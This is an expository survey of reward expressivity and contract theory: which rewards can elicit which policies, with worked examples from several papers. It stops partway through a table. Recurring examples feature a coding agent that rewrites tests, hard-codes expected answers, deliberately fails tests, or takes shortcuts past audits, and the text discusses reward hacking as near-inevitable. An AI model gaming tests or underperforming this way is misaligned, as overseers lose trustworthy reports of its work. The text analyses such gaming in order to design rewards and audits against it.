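Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether some reward makes a given list of deterministic policies optimal and all others worse. The test is a linear program whose unknowns are the rewards. It requires the listed policies to have the same return and every policy on the "fringe" to earn at least ε less. The fringe consists of the unlisted policies that differ from a listed one in just one state. The program maximizes ε, with a cap on the size of the rewards because otherwise doubling them would double ε. A suitable reward exists only if the maximum ε is positive, in which case the program's solution is one.

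Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can improve any policy that isn't optimal by changing its action in one state at a time. Repeating such improvements from any unlisted policy eventually leads to an optimal one. If that optimal policy is on the list, then the policy just before the sequence first reaches the list is in the fringe. This fringe policy is at least as good as the starting policy, and every listed policy beats it, so every listed policy also beats the starting policy. A similar argument shows that the optimal policy can't be off the list.

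In the two rooms, the fringe consists of always taking action 1 and always taking action 2. The acceptable policies must tie, so 5.26a and 4.74b must both equal some number x. Beating the first fringe policy requires x to be at least ε. Beating the second requires 2x to be at most x − ε, so x must be at most −ε. Both conditions can hold only if ε is zero or less.

When rewards can take any value, the test runs in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. If every reward must be 0 or 1, finding rewards that rank policies in a required way is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

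Abel and colleagues ran the test on small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, using 200 random lists of policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some lists had no suitable reward. The share of lists with a suitable reward fell as the lists grew longer and as their policies differed more from each other.

Under Skalse and Abate's rule, if every policy reaches every state, no reward can make two deterministic policies the only optimal deterministic ones unless they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, which make 3,240 pairs. Only 324 of those pairs differ in a single state, so a suitable reward exists for one pair in ten.

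Far more lists of acceptable policies pass a looser test, in which every acceptable policy must beat every unacceptable one but the acceptable ones don't have to tie. In the two rooms, suppose that every policy is acceptable except always taking action 2. No reward makes exactly those three acceptable policies tie for best. But deducting 1 for every use of action 2 gives them returns of 0, −5.26 and −4.74, while always taking action 2 gets −10. The drawback is that an agent trained all the way to the optimum will always take action 1, so the other acceptable policies matter only if training stops early.

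In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a fire, and 35 per cent of its moves slipped sideways. Abel and colleagues chose two very cautious policies, which steer away from the fire and rely on slips to make progress. An agent trained on a reward designed for these policies quickly learned one of them. The usual reward, with 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, produced similar but not identical behaviour, because it makes slightly different policies optimal.

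### Passing a threshold instead of being optimal

A trainer could also accept any policy whose return reaches some threshold. Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that one reward with one threshold can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if the convex hulls of the two groups don't meet. This means that no mixture of acceptable policies has the same visit frequencies as a mixture of unacceptable ones.

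The two-room task also fails this test. Choosing between the two acceptable policies by coin toss means taking each action half the time in each room, and so does choosing between the two unacceptable ones by coin toss.

The condition is much weaker when the trainer can use several rewards, each with its own threshold. It requires only that no unacceptable policy has the same visit frequencies as a mixture of acceptable ones. The frequencies of a deterministic policy are a corner of the set of possible frequencies, so they are never a mixture of other frequencies. Any task that sorts deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable therefore meets the condition, as long as no acceptable policy has the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. Miura shows that the trainer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

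Two rewards, each with a minimum return, are enough to single out the right policies in the two-room example. The first reward gives 1 for each use of action 2, and the return must be at least 2. The second deducts 1 for each use, and the return must be at least −8. A policy meets both conditions if its discounted use of action 2 is between 2 and 8. The four policies have discounted uses of 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10, so only the two intended policies meet both conditions.

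But an agent that chooses at random every time has a discounted count of 5 for action 2, so it passes too, although it often takes the same action in both rooms. This is unavoidable because any mixture of policies that meet a threshold also meets it. A trainer can use Miura's result to sort a fixed list of policies, but training can still find a random policy that isn't on the list.

### States the agent never reaches

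Policies with the same visit frequencies earn the same return under every reward on states and actions, so no such reward can favour one over another. We can call this the equal-visits principle. It applies whenever two policies differ only in states that neither reaches. For example, the two agents that ask for help forever would treat the logs differently if the tests passed, but neither ever reaches that state.

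Rewarding whole histories instead of single steps can't separate two policies with the same visit frequencies. Subramani and colleagues prove that two policies have the same visit frequencies exactly when they produce every possible history with the same probability. The frequencies determine a policy's action probabilities in every state it reaches, so two policies with the same frequencies behave the same way in all of those states. To separate them, the trainer would have to score the policy itself, for example by inspecting its code.

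This theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state. If an agent has a memory, it can have the same visit frequencies as another agent but produce different histories. Suppose one agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between Repair and Tamper. A second agent attempts a repair two times in three whenever the tests fail, and otherwise rewrites the tests. Both have the same visit frequencies, but the first agent never rewrites the tests after a failed repair, while the second does so at its second step with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 15 per cent. No reward on states and actions can separate these agents, but a penalty for rewriting the tests after a failed repair can.

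If the agent reaches a state very rarely, a reward can only weakly separate policies that differ there. With a visit frequency of one in a million, a reward difference of 1 in that state changes the return by a millionth. The trainer can increase the reward difference or start some training runs in that state, but both require knowing about the state in advance. Neither helps with behaviour that appears only after training, in situations that training never included.

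### Risk, and being able to go back

Skalse and Abate, who want a reward to rank all policies correctly, find natural tasks for which no reward can.

One kind of task involves risk. A trainer might prefer a policy that always earns a total reward of 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second earns 5.5 on average. Taking the square root of the total reproduces this preference, since the safe policy then averages about 2.24 and the risky one about 1.66. So the trainer might look for a new reward whose total is always the square root of the old total.

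Skalse and Abate prove that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce the risk aversion that comes from taking the square root of the total reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, one total is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and a change of that kind doesn't affect attitudes to risk. For example, suppose two tasks each add 1 to the total when they succeed. Under the square root, the first success is worth 1 and the second only 0.41. But a reward that depends only on the current state and action must give the same amount for success at the second task whether or not the first succeeded.

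There is an exception when only one route leads to each state. The state then determines the whole history, so, as Skalse and Abate note, the trainer can choose a reward whose total is any function of the original total. They regard this as a poor solution because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward may not work in another one.

Their other example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". They call such tasks modal because the tasks depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Suppose a robot cleans two houses. The cellar door opens from both sides in one house and locks behind the robot in the other, so going into the cellar is fine in the first and a mistake in the second. For either house alone, the trainer can write an ordinary reward that penalises every state with no way back, but no single reward on states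 and actions is right for both. Skalse and Abate prove that the same holds for every modal task that really depends on the environment.

This matters if the robot trains in a simulation that is wrong about the door. Skalse and Abate argue that listing the states with no way back defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unknown environments. They sketch, but haven't tested, an alternative in which the agent separately learns how easily it could return from each state, and its reward for the main task falls when returning becomes hard.

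Abel and colleagues describe a related problem for rewards that depend only on the state. They consider two environments with the same two states. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. An agent that does this settles in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second, so no single reward on states can produce the behaviour in both. A reward that also depends on the action can, if it gives 0 for the two correct choices and −1 for the others.

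### Rewarding whole histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and his co-authors answer many of these examples by letting the reward depend on more. They start from a trainer's preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a record of everything the agent has observed and done. They assume the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify expected utility:

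- The trainer can compare any two lotteries.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- If one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result. This is the independence axiom.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms can be represented by a number u for each history, so that the better lottery is the one with the higher average u. The reward for a new step t after a history h can then be

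r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards over a run, everything cancels except the value of the final history. The square-root trainer can now give a reward of 1 for the first success and 0.41 for the second.

A fifth axiom determines when the reward can depend on the latest step alone. Adding the same step to the front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a discount for that step. The discount is never negative, so it can't reverse the preference. The two-room task breaks this axiom because action 2 on the right is better than action 1 if the agent has just taken action 1 on the left, and worse if it has just taken action 2 there.

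The solution is to add the agent's last action to the state. The trainer then deducts 1 whenever the agent repeats that action. Both acceptable policies earn 0. Always taking the same action earns −(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9, and always choosing at random earns −4.5. This reward also ranks the random policy below the acceptable ones, which Miura's two thresholds do not do.

A small memory of this kind is often enough. The comparison by Subramani and colleagues includes "reward machines", which track a few features of the history and adjust the reward accordingly. Rewards that can depend on the whole history are much harder to use. Abel and colleagues note that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* warns that a trainer with limited memory may not be able to compute such a reward.

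### What histories don't rescue

Reward still cannot single out some of the earlier policies. Policies that differ only in states they never reach produce the same histories, so the equal-visits principle still applies to them. Reward also still cannot express modal tasks. A robot that enters the cellar and stays there produces the same history in both houses, whether or not the door has locked behind it. The trainer can fix this by adding the type of door to the state, but only if someone knows the type.

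Whether a reward can single out a random policy depends on whether the agent can remember its earlier moves. Suppose the agent plays three rounds of rock, paper, scissors, and the trainer gives a reward of 1 if it uses each move exactly once. An agent that can't remember earlier rounds does best by choosing evenly at random, which succeeds two times in nine, while a fixed move never succeeds. So this reward, which depends on the whole history, singles out a random policy. But an agent with a memory can play rock, then paper, then scissors, and succeed every time. Any random plan for such an agent is a random choice among deterministic plans, at least one of which does as well, so no reward can single out the random plan. Language models can see the conversation so far, so they are closer to the agent with a memory.

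Reward also cannot capture some attitudes to risk. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to take an additional 1. Suppose the trainer scores each policy by its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total.

| Policy | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 1 only after a 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
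| Always take the 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always take it after a 0, and two times in three after a 1 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Once the state records the first payment, the best policy is deterministic, so a reward can strictly elicit it. But no reward on histories can reproduce the trainer's full ranking. The third policy produces the same histories as a lottery over the first two, so its average reward must lie between theirs, but the trainer ranks it below both.

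Subramani and colleagues prove a similar result for goals that set a minimum probability. Suppose a company wants an agent to refer at least half of its doubtful cases to a human and doesn't mind if it refers more. If referring a case earns more reward than handling it, the agent does best to refer every case. If referring earns less, the agent does best to refer none, and if the two earn the same, it has no reason to prefer any rate. The company's goal breaks the independence axiom. The company considers referring half the cases and referring all of them equally good. But if the agent follows either policy only half the time and otherwise refers nothing, it refers a quarter of the cases under the first policy and half under the second, and only the second rate is acceptable. A cap on a second score, such as average harm, can break the axiom in the same way.

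Some goals that break the axioms, such as the referral target, still seem reasonable, since organisations often set minimum rates for ordinary reasons such as limited staff. Subramani and colleagues raise the question of whether such goals are unreasonable, which would mean it doesn't matter that rewards can't express them, but they don't settle it. A company could use a method that enforces the rate directly instead of a reward, but more expressive objectives have drawbacks too. Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 formalisms they compared is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

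## Rewards that see only outcomes or scores

A trainer often sees only the result of an agent's work. A company that rewards code for passing tests may not know whether the agent repaired the program or found a way around the tests. Economists study the same problem in employment, where an employer who can't watch a worker has to pay for results. In their standard model, each action has a cost to the agent and a known probability of leading to each outcome. The employer sets a payment for each outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. Economists call an action implementable if some payment rule makes it optimal for the agent.

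*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) lists AI agents among the model's applications. For example, a brand might pay a marketing agent for audience engagement instead of by the token. Much of contract theory is about finding the cheapest way to implement an action. Rewards cost a trainer nothing, so the important question for training is which actions at least one payment rule can implement.

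### What an action costs a trained model

A language model doesn't get tired, so something else has to limit its effort, such as computation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat effort as a limited amount of computation that the model divides among different aspects of a task. If it uses tokens to check an answer, it has fewer left for writing it. Such a limit works much like a fixed penalty per unit of effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that for any such penalty, some budget of effort leads to identical behaviour.

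Trainers add other penalties themselves. Discounting penalises slow methods, and a trainer may deduct reward for long answers or for departing from the model that training started from. A model may also have preferences of its own. Wang and Huang assume only that the model behaves as if it were maximising an objective of the right form, so it need not feel or calculate any of these penalties or preferences.

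A constant reward makes all actions tie unless some reduce the agent's own payoff more than others, as with the coding agent whose payoff fell with each attempted repair. It can therefore be true that no reward elicits a certain action, even when the trainer may use any reward on outcomes. The trainer can remove some of these reductions, such as a deduction for length, but not those that come from the model's limited computation.

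### Careful work and its cheaper copy

Suppose a company pays an agent an amount w for passing a test and nothing for failing it. Careful work passes 60 per cent of the time, a shortcut always passes, and idling never does.

| Action | Chance of passing | Cost | Expected payment minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 60% | 4 | 0.6w − 4 |
| Shortcut | 100% | 3 | w − 3 |
| Idling | 0% | 0 | 0 |
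| Shortcut 60% of the time, otherwise idling | 60% | 1.8 | 0.6w − 1.8 |

Careful work matches or beats idling only if w is at least 6.67, and matches or beats the shortcut only if w is at most −2.5, so no w satisfies both conditions. Adding a reward for failure wouldn't help, because the agent's choice depends only on the difference between the rewards for success and failure.

The last row shows why. An agent that takes the shortcut 60 per cent of the time and otherwise idles passes as often as a careful one, so it receives the same expected payment under every payment rule, but its cost is 2.2 lower. Its net payoff is an average of the payoffs from the shortcut and idling, so under any rule at least one of them must beat careful work by at least 2.2. At w = 3 both beat it by exactly 2.2. The agent has no reason to mix the two. It will take the shortcut if w is above 3 and idle if w is below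 3.

### The implementability theorem

The general result, which the survey by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen credits to Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz (1991), is this:

*Some payment rule makes an action optimal exactly when no mixture of the other actions gives the same probabilities of all outcomes at a strictly lower expected cost.*

The example already showed one direction. Under every rule, a cheaper copy earns the same expected payment as the action and costs less, so at least one action in the copy does better than the original action.

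For the other direction, let action i cost cᵢ and lead to outcome j with probability pᵢⱼ, and let tⱼ be the payment for outcome j. We can assume that payments are never negative, since adding the same amount to all of them changes no choice. Action i is optimal if, for every other action k,

Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − pₖⱼ) · tⱼ ≥ cᵢ − cₖ.

The left side is the extra payment that i brings compared with k, and the right side is its extra cost. Suppose we multiply each of these inequalities by a number λₖ that isn't negative and add them up:

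Σⱼ [Σₖ λₖ (pᵢⱼ − pₖⱼ)] · tⱼ ≥ Σₖ λₖ (cᵢ − cₖ).

If no square bracket is positive, the left side can't be above zero, so a positive right side makes the inequality impossible. No payment rule can then satisfy all the original inequalities. Conversely, by linear-programming duality, if no payment rule satisfies them all, some choice of the λₖ produces such a contradiction.

In linear programming terms, the search for payments is the primal problem. The dual problem is to maximize the right side while keeping every bracket at or below zero. Setting every λₖ to zero satisfies these constraints, so the dual always has a feasible solution. If the right side can be positive, it has no upper limit, because doubling every λₖ doubles it. By duality, the primal has no solution exactly when the right side has no upper limit.

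Dividing the λₖ by their sum makes them add up to 1, so they define a mixture of actions. Each bracket is now the probability of an outcome under action i minus its probability under the mixture. No bracket is positive, so every outcome is at least as likely under the mixture as under action i. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so they must be equal. Since the right side is positive, the mixture also has a lower cost than action i, which makes it the copy that the theorem requires. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof in full.

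The result resembles Pearce's lemma, with the cheaper copy as the dominating mixture. Here the mixture must match the action's outcome probabilities exactly because payments have no upper limit. If the mixture produced some outcome slightly less often than the action did, a large enough payment for that outcome would outweigh the mixture's lower cost.

The theorem can rule out bad behaviour as easily as good. If an agent could sabotage a program without ever affecting the tests, but doing so took extra computation, honest work would produce the same test results with less computation, so no reward for test results could elicit the sabotage. If the sabotage took no extra computation, the two would tie under every such reward, as policies with equal visit frequencies do.

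### Adding an audit

The company can make careful work implementable by looking at more than the test result. Suppose it audits every pass, and the audit flags half of the passes from the shortcut and none from careful work. The last column gives the agent's payoff if the company pays 10 for a clean pass, deducts 10 for a flagged pass and pays nothing for a failure.

| Action | Clean pass | Flagged pass | Fail | Cost | Payoff |
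|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 60% | 0% | 40% | 4 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3 | −3 |
| Idling | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Careful work is now the only optimal action. No mixture of the other actions produces the same outcomes, since any mixture that ever passes is also flagged some of the time. With an audit this good, giving no reward for a flagged pass would work as well as the deduction, provided a clean pass earns more than 10. If a clean pass earns 12, careful work nets 3.2 and the shortcut nets 3.

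An unreliable audit can still make careful work implementable, but only if it flags the two kinds of pass at different rates. If it flagged 10 per cent of all passes whatever their source, the mixture of shortcut and idling would again produce the same distribution of results as careful work, with 54 per cent clean passes, 6 per cent flagged passes and 40 per cent failures.

Even a small difference between the rates is enough in theory, though it requires large rewards. Let δ be the difference, and let G be the gap between the payments for a clean pass and a flagged one. The mixture passes as often as careful work, but its chance of being flagged is 0.6δ higher. This reduces its expected payment by 0.6δG, which must at least offset its saving of 2.2, so G must be at least 2.2/(0.6δ), or about 3.7/δ. Any gap of that size is enough if the company sets a suitable payment for failure. G must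 be at least about 7.3 when the audit flags half of the shortcut's passes and no careful ones, and about 367 when the rates differ by one percentage point.

If the company's scores must stay within a range of 10, an audit without false alarms has to catch at least 37 per cent of shortcuts for the scores to elicit careful work. In practice, a limited range of rewards can make careful work impossible to elicit even when no exact copy of it exists.

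### When better results never earn less

Nothing so far prevents a payment rule from paying less for a better result. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give an example where the contract that costs the employer least pays 3.93 for a result worth 5, 2.04 for one worth 5.1 and nothing for one worth 5.2. They point out that a salesperson on such a contract would have reason to hide or cancel orders.

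A payment rule is monotone if a better result never earns less. Dütting and colleagues prove that some monotone rule implements an action exactly when no lower-cost mixture of the other actions is at least as likely as the action to reach each level of result. The proof is nearly the same as before. Any monotone rule consists of a base payment plus a bonus for reaching each successive level, so we can replace the probability of each outcome with the probability of reaching each level. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the mixture need not match the action.

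Suppose a program has ten tests, two of which contradict its specification. An honest repair passes eight of them and takes 2 units of effort. Code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers passes all ten and takes 1 unit. Idling passes none and takes no effort. No monotone rule elicits the honest repair, because the special-purpose code gets at least as much reward for less effort. A rule that gives a reward of 5 for passing exactly eight tests, and 0 otherwise, does elicit it. Reward minus effort is then 3 for the honest repair, −1 for the special-purpose code and 0 for idling.

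But this rule stops working if the agent can recognise eight tests and deliberately fail the other two, also at a cost of 1. The agent would then produce the same result as the honest repair at a lower cost, so no rule could elicit the honest repair. More generally, if an agent can always lower its own results at no cost, it can take any lower-cost mixture of behaviours that does better than the target behaviour and make its results match the target's exactly, so the trainer gains nothing by using non-monotone rewards.

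### Leaving the rule uncertain

Employers sometimes write vague contracts, such as ones that require "superior materials" without saying what counts. Dütting and colleagues study what an employer gains by making a contract ambiguous on purpose. In their model, the worker knows that any of several payment rules might apply, and judges each action by the rule that would leave the worker worst off for taking it.

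In the careful-work example, let Rule A give a reward of 10 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let Rule B give 0 for a pass and 15 for a failure.

| Action | Payoff under Rule A | Payoff under Rule B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 7 | −3 | −3 |
| Idling | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Shortcut 60% of the time, otherwise idling | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

An agent that must choose one of the first three rows chooses careful work, because Rule A deters idling and Rule B deters the shortcut. No single pass/fail rule could make it do so. In general, an ambiguous contract can implement an action unless some other single action has the same outcome probabilities and a lower cost. A lower-cost mixture of actions no longer rules it out. For each alternative with different probabilities, the employer can include a rule that pays only for an outcome that the alternative produces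 less often than the intended action.

The weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that an agent able to toss a coin gets 4.2 whichever rule applies, so it prefers the mixture to careful work. Dütting and colleagues use the minimax theorem to prove that when the agent can randomise, an ordinary contract can achieve everything an ambiguous one can. They connect this with Howard Raiffa's 1961 remark that people who dislike unknown odds can replace them with known ones by tossing a coin. Economists still disagree about whether a private coin toss has this effect on people.

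The case against ambiguity seems stronger for trained models. Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, and training responds to average reward. If a company switched between Rules A and B by coin toss, the agent would in effect face their average, which gives 5 for a pass and 7.5 for a failure, and it would learn to idle. If a method instead ranked policies by their lowest average return across the rules, a random policy could still score highest.

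### Dents in the trade-off frontier

A reward function can set the reward for each outcome separately. Many trainers use simpler rewards, proportional to a single score or to a sum of several scores with fixed weights. These can elicit fewer behaviours.

In an example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, three actions produce results worth 1, 3 and 6 at costs of 0, 1 and 2. An agent paid a fixed share α of the result gets 3α − 1 from the middle action. That is at least as good as the first action only if α is at least 1/2, and at least as good as the last only if α is at most 1/3, so no fixed share elicits the middle action. Paying 2 for any result of at least 3 does elicit it. The fixed share fails because taking the first action 60 per cent of the time and the last 40 per cent also gives an average result of 3, at an average cost of only 0.8. To rule out an action under a proportional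 reward, a lower-cost mixture has to match only the action's average result, not the probability of each outcome.

The same happens with two scores. When m = 1, the short, medium and long answers T, M and B score 3, 1 and 0 with panel L and 0, 1 and 3 with panel R. Medium answers lie on the trade-off frontier of these three policies, which means that neither of the others does at least as well on both scores and better on one. But on a graph of the two scores, M lies below the straight line from T to B, so no weighting of the panels makes it optimal. If a company slowly shifts weight from panel L to panel R, the agent will therefore jump from short answers to long ones.

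Tossing a coin between T and B gives an average of 1.5 on each score, so once the agent can randomise, the dent disappears and M is no longer on the frontier. The coin toss beats M if the company cares about average scores over many answers. But if the company wants each answer to be acceptable to both panels, the coin toss is bad, because every answer gets a 0 from one of the panels.

A company with the second aim can reward each answer by the lower of its two scores. Medium answers then earn 1, and short answers, long answers and the coin toss earn 0. This works because the company calculates the reward from both scores of the same answer.

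Taking the lower of the two *average* scores is a different objective, and no reward can express it. Under it, the coin toss is worth 1.5 and T and B are each worth 0, but no reward can rank a mixture above every policy in it. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if an objective ranks policies only by their returns under several rewards, and a single reward gives the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards also gives it.

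Two policies with the same return under each of the original rewards must tie under the objective, so they must also tie under the single reward. Returns are linear in the visit frequencies, and a linear function that stays constant whenever several others do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, but a company may need only the right optimum. Suppose it wants the highest possible safety score and cares about helpfulness only among policies that tie on safety. No single reward reproduces this ranking in general, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small loss of safety. With finitely many states and actions, though, a large enough weight on safety ensures that the optimal policies are the ones the company wants. The reward may still rank other policies wrongly, which matters if training stops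 before reaching an optimum.

### Effort that raises several scores at once

Kleinberg and Raghavan study agents who divide their effort among several activities. In their main example, a teacher sees a student's test score and homework score. Studying raises both scores, cheating on the test raises only the test score, and copying homework answers raises only the homework score. The student has a fixed amount of time and wants the highest grade. Each score may show diminishing returns to effort.

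Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. The teacher can still get the student to spend all the time studying, even though cheating raises the test score faster and copying raises the homework score faster. These are the same numbers as for T, M and B with m = 2, so if there are no diminishing returns, studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

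If an hour of studying adds only 1 to each score, no sensible grading scheme will make the student study. The student can replace the hour with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same two scores, and have 20 minutes left to raise them further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test using a number they call κ. For any activity, κ is the fewest total hours, spent on any activities, that raise every score at least as much as one hour of that activity does. A linear program can compute it. κ is never more than 1, because an hour of the activity itself is always enough. If κ is below 1, an agent facing a monotone rule will never spend time on the activity, but if κ equals 1, the teacher can get the agent to spend all its time on it. In the example, κ for studying is 1 when an hour of studying adds 2 to each score and 2/3 when it adds 1.

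They also prove that if any monotone rule elicits a given division of effort, some weighted sum of the scores does too. This holds because a student can combine activities within a single course. A student who spends half the time cheating and half copying can do moderately well on both scores, and diminishing returns only make such combinations better, so the frontier of achievable scores never bends inward. The medium answers, which the lower of two scores could elicit but a weighted sum couldn't, are different because a single answer can't be both short and long.

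The proof uses the same duality as the implementability theorem. The answer doesn't depend on how much time the agent has or how quickly returns diminish, and the teacher needs those facts only to find the right weights.

Sometimes monotone rules can elicit each of two activities separately but not both together. With the first set of numbers, a teacher who counts only the test will elicit cheating, and one who counts only homework will elicit copying. But no monotone rule, however badly chosen, makes a student do both, because an hour divided equally between them adds 1.5 to each score, and 45 minutes of studying does the same. This can be a problem when the evaluator wants several activities at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that finding the largest set of desired activities that one rule can elicit together is NP-hard in general.

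The test gives trainers a reason to use several measures that require different tricks. Suppose there are n scores, each with its own trick that raises it by g per hour, while honest work raises all of them by h per hour. Matching an hour of honest work then takes nh/g hours of tricks, so honest work is elicitable if h is at least g/n. Honest work must be as fast as the trick when there is one score, but it can be a tenth as fast when there are ten. This advantage disappears if one trick, such as altering the program that records the scores, raises all of them at once.

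Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into scores and that this is the same for all agents. A trainer may not know every trick a model could find, so a calculated κ of 1 could be too optimistic.

### Qualities that no score measures

An activity that raises no score has a κ of zero, so an agent that cares only about its score will spend no time on it. Wang and Huang consider a less extreme agent that gives some weight to what the company really wants and some to the evaluation.

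Suppose a company values accuracy and clear explanation equally, and each grows with the square root of the effort an agent spends on it. The best split of effort is half and half. If the evaluation measures only clarity, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the company's real aims, clarity has an effective weight of 1 and accuracy 1/2. Because of the square roots, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so it spends 80 per cent on clarity. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent never spends more than the ideal effort on unmeasured qualities and usually spends less. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable whatever the training method, since any evaluation produces fewer numbers than a task has qualities.

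This conclusion seems too strong. Their calculation assumes that the evaluation gives some qualities no weight, but an evaluation that produces few numbers can still give weight to every quality. A single score that reflected accuracy and clarity in the right proportions would cause no distortion. The problem is that such a score is hard to build.

The same objection applies to their argument about tools. They assume that each useful pair of tools adds a new quality to check, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. But one check on the final result can respond to mistakes in many pairs of tools at once, even if it can't identify which pair caused them.

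### Eliciting outputs from language models

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) extends the substitution test to language models. The model's output takes the place of the student's time. A list of numbers describes the output, and each number measures how much of some characteristic, such as a topic, the output has. The designer can reward only broader features because instructions are imprecise. The model may also be unable to produce some characteristics without others.

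An output is elicitable in their model exactly when the language model can't make a small change that uses less of its budget and lowers none of the features. Limits on what the language model can do may therefore make an output easier to elicit, because they remove some alternatives. Similarly, if the agent can't take the shortcut, a payment of 6.67 or more for a pass makes careful work implementable.

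One of their examples has almost the same structure as the classroom example. Each unit of the first characteristic raises one feature by 1, each unit of the second raises another feature by 1, and each unit of the third raises both by 0.6. No reward elicits half a unit of each of the first two, because 0.83 units of the third has the same effect on the features and uses less of the budget. But the designer can ask one copy of the model for the first characteristic and another for the second, then combine the results.

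Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tried this by asking GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to list titles of research papers. They wanted a list balanced between complexity theory, a branch of computer science, and macroeconomics, but the prompts could name only the broader fields of computer science theory and economics. They then used the same model separately to judge which topics each title belonged to. Mechanism design, which lies between the two fields, was the third characteristic. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the share of titles on each topic.

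| List | Complexity theory | Macroeconomics | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for computer science theory | 70–77% | 0% | 4–8% |
| Prompt for economics | 0% | 74–81% | 3–6% |
| The two lists combined | 39–47% | 43–51% | 3–6% |
| Closest list from a single prompt | 68–80% | 0–1% | 5–12% |

The last row comes from trying every prompt of a fixed form, which could include or exclude each field and join fields with "and" or "or". None came close to the balanced list. When the prompt could name complexity theory and macroeconomics directly, a single list was balanced, averaging 52 per cent on one topic and 51 per cent on the other (a title can count towards both).

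Keeping only the titles shared by two lists had smaller effects. In one test, 87 per cent of the shared titles were about deep learning and none were about older language-processing methods, compared with 83 and 11 per cent in the closest list from a single prompt. In another, 22 per cent of the shared titles were about distributed systems, compared with 39 per cent in the closest single-prompt list. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini gave similar results in almost all the variations that Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tried.

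These experiments set the model's goal by prompting rather than training, so they don't test what a reward signal can elicit. The results also depend heavily on the small set of permitted prompts. A designer who could write "take half the titles from each field" might well have got a balanced list from one prompt, so the first experiment is better evidence about what a designer can't get with coarse prompts than about what the model can't do.

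## Training that starts from an existing model

Companies rarely train a language model by reward alone. They start with a reference model, which has already learned from large amounts of text, and they usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as training moves the model away from this reference. The penalty changes many of the earlier results because, unlike the return, it isn't linear in the visit frequencies.

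### The exponential formula

Suppose a model gives one response to a prompt. The reference model gives response y with probability p₀(y), the trained model gives it with probability p(y), and the trainer's reward for it is r(y). The usual penalty is a number β, the penalty strength, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/p₀(y)). The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. The aim of training is then to maximise

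Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/p₀(y)).

Exactly one policy does so:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each new probability is proportional to the old one times the exponential of the reward divided by the penalty strength.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a short proof for rewards of 0 or 1, and the same steps work for any finite rewards. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β · log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

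β · log Z − β · Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/p*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second subtracts β times the divergence of p from p*, which is zero only if p equals p*.

Suppose the reference model is asked to fix a failing program. It produces an honest repair 20 per cent of the time, rewrites the tests 2 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. The trainer gives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, and β is 0.1. Passing then multiplies a response's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

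| Result | Reference model | After training |
|---|---|---|
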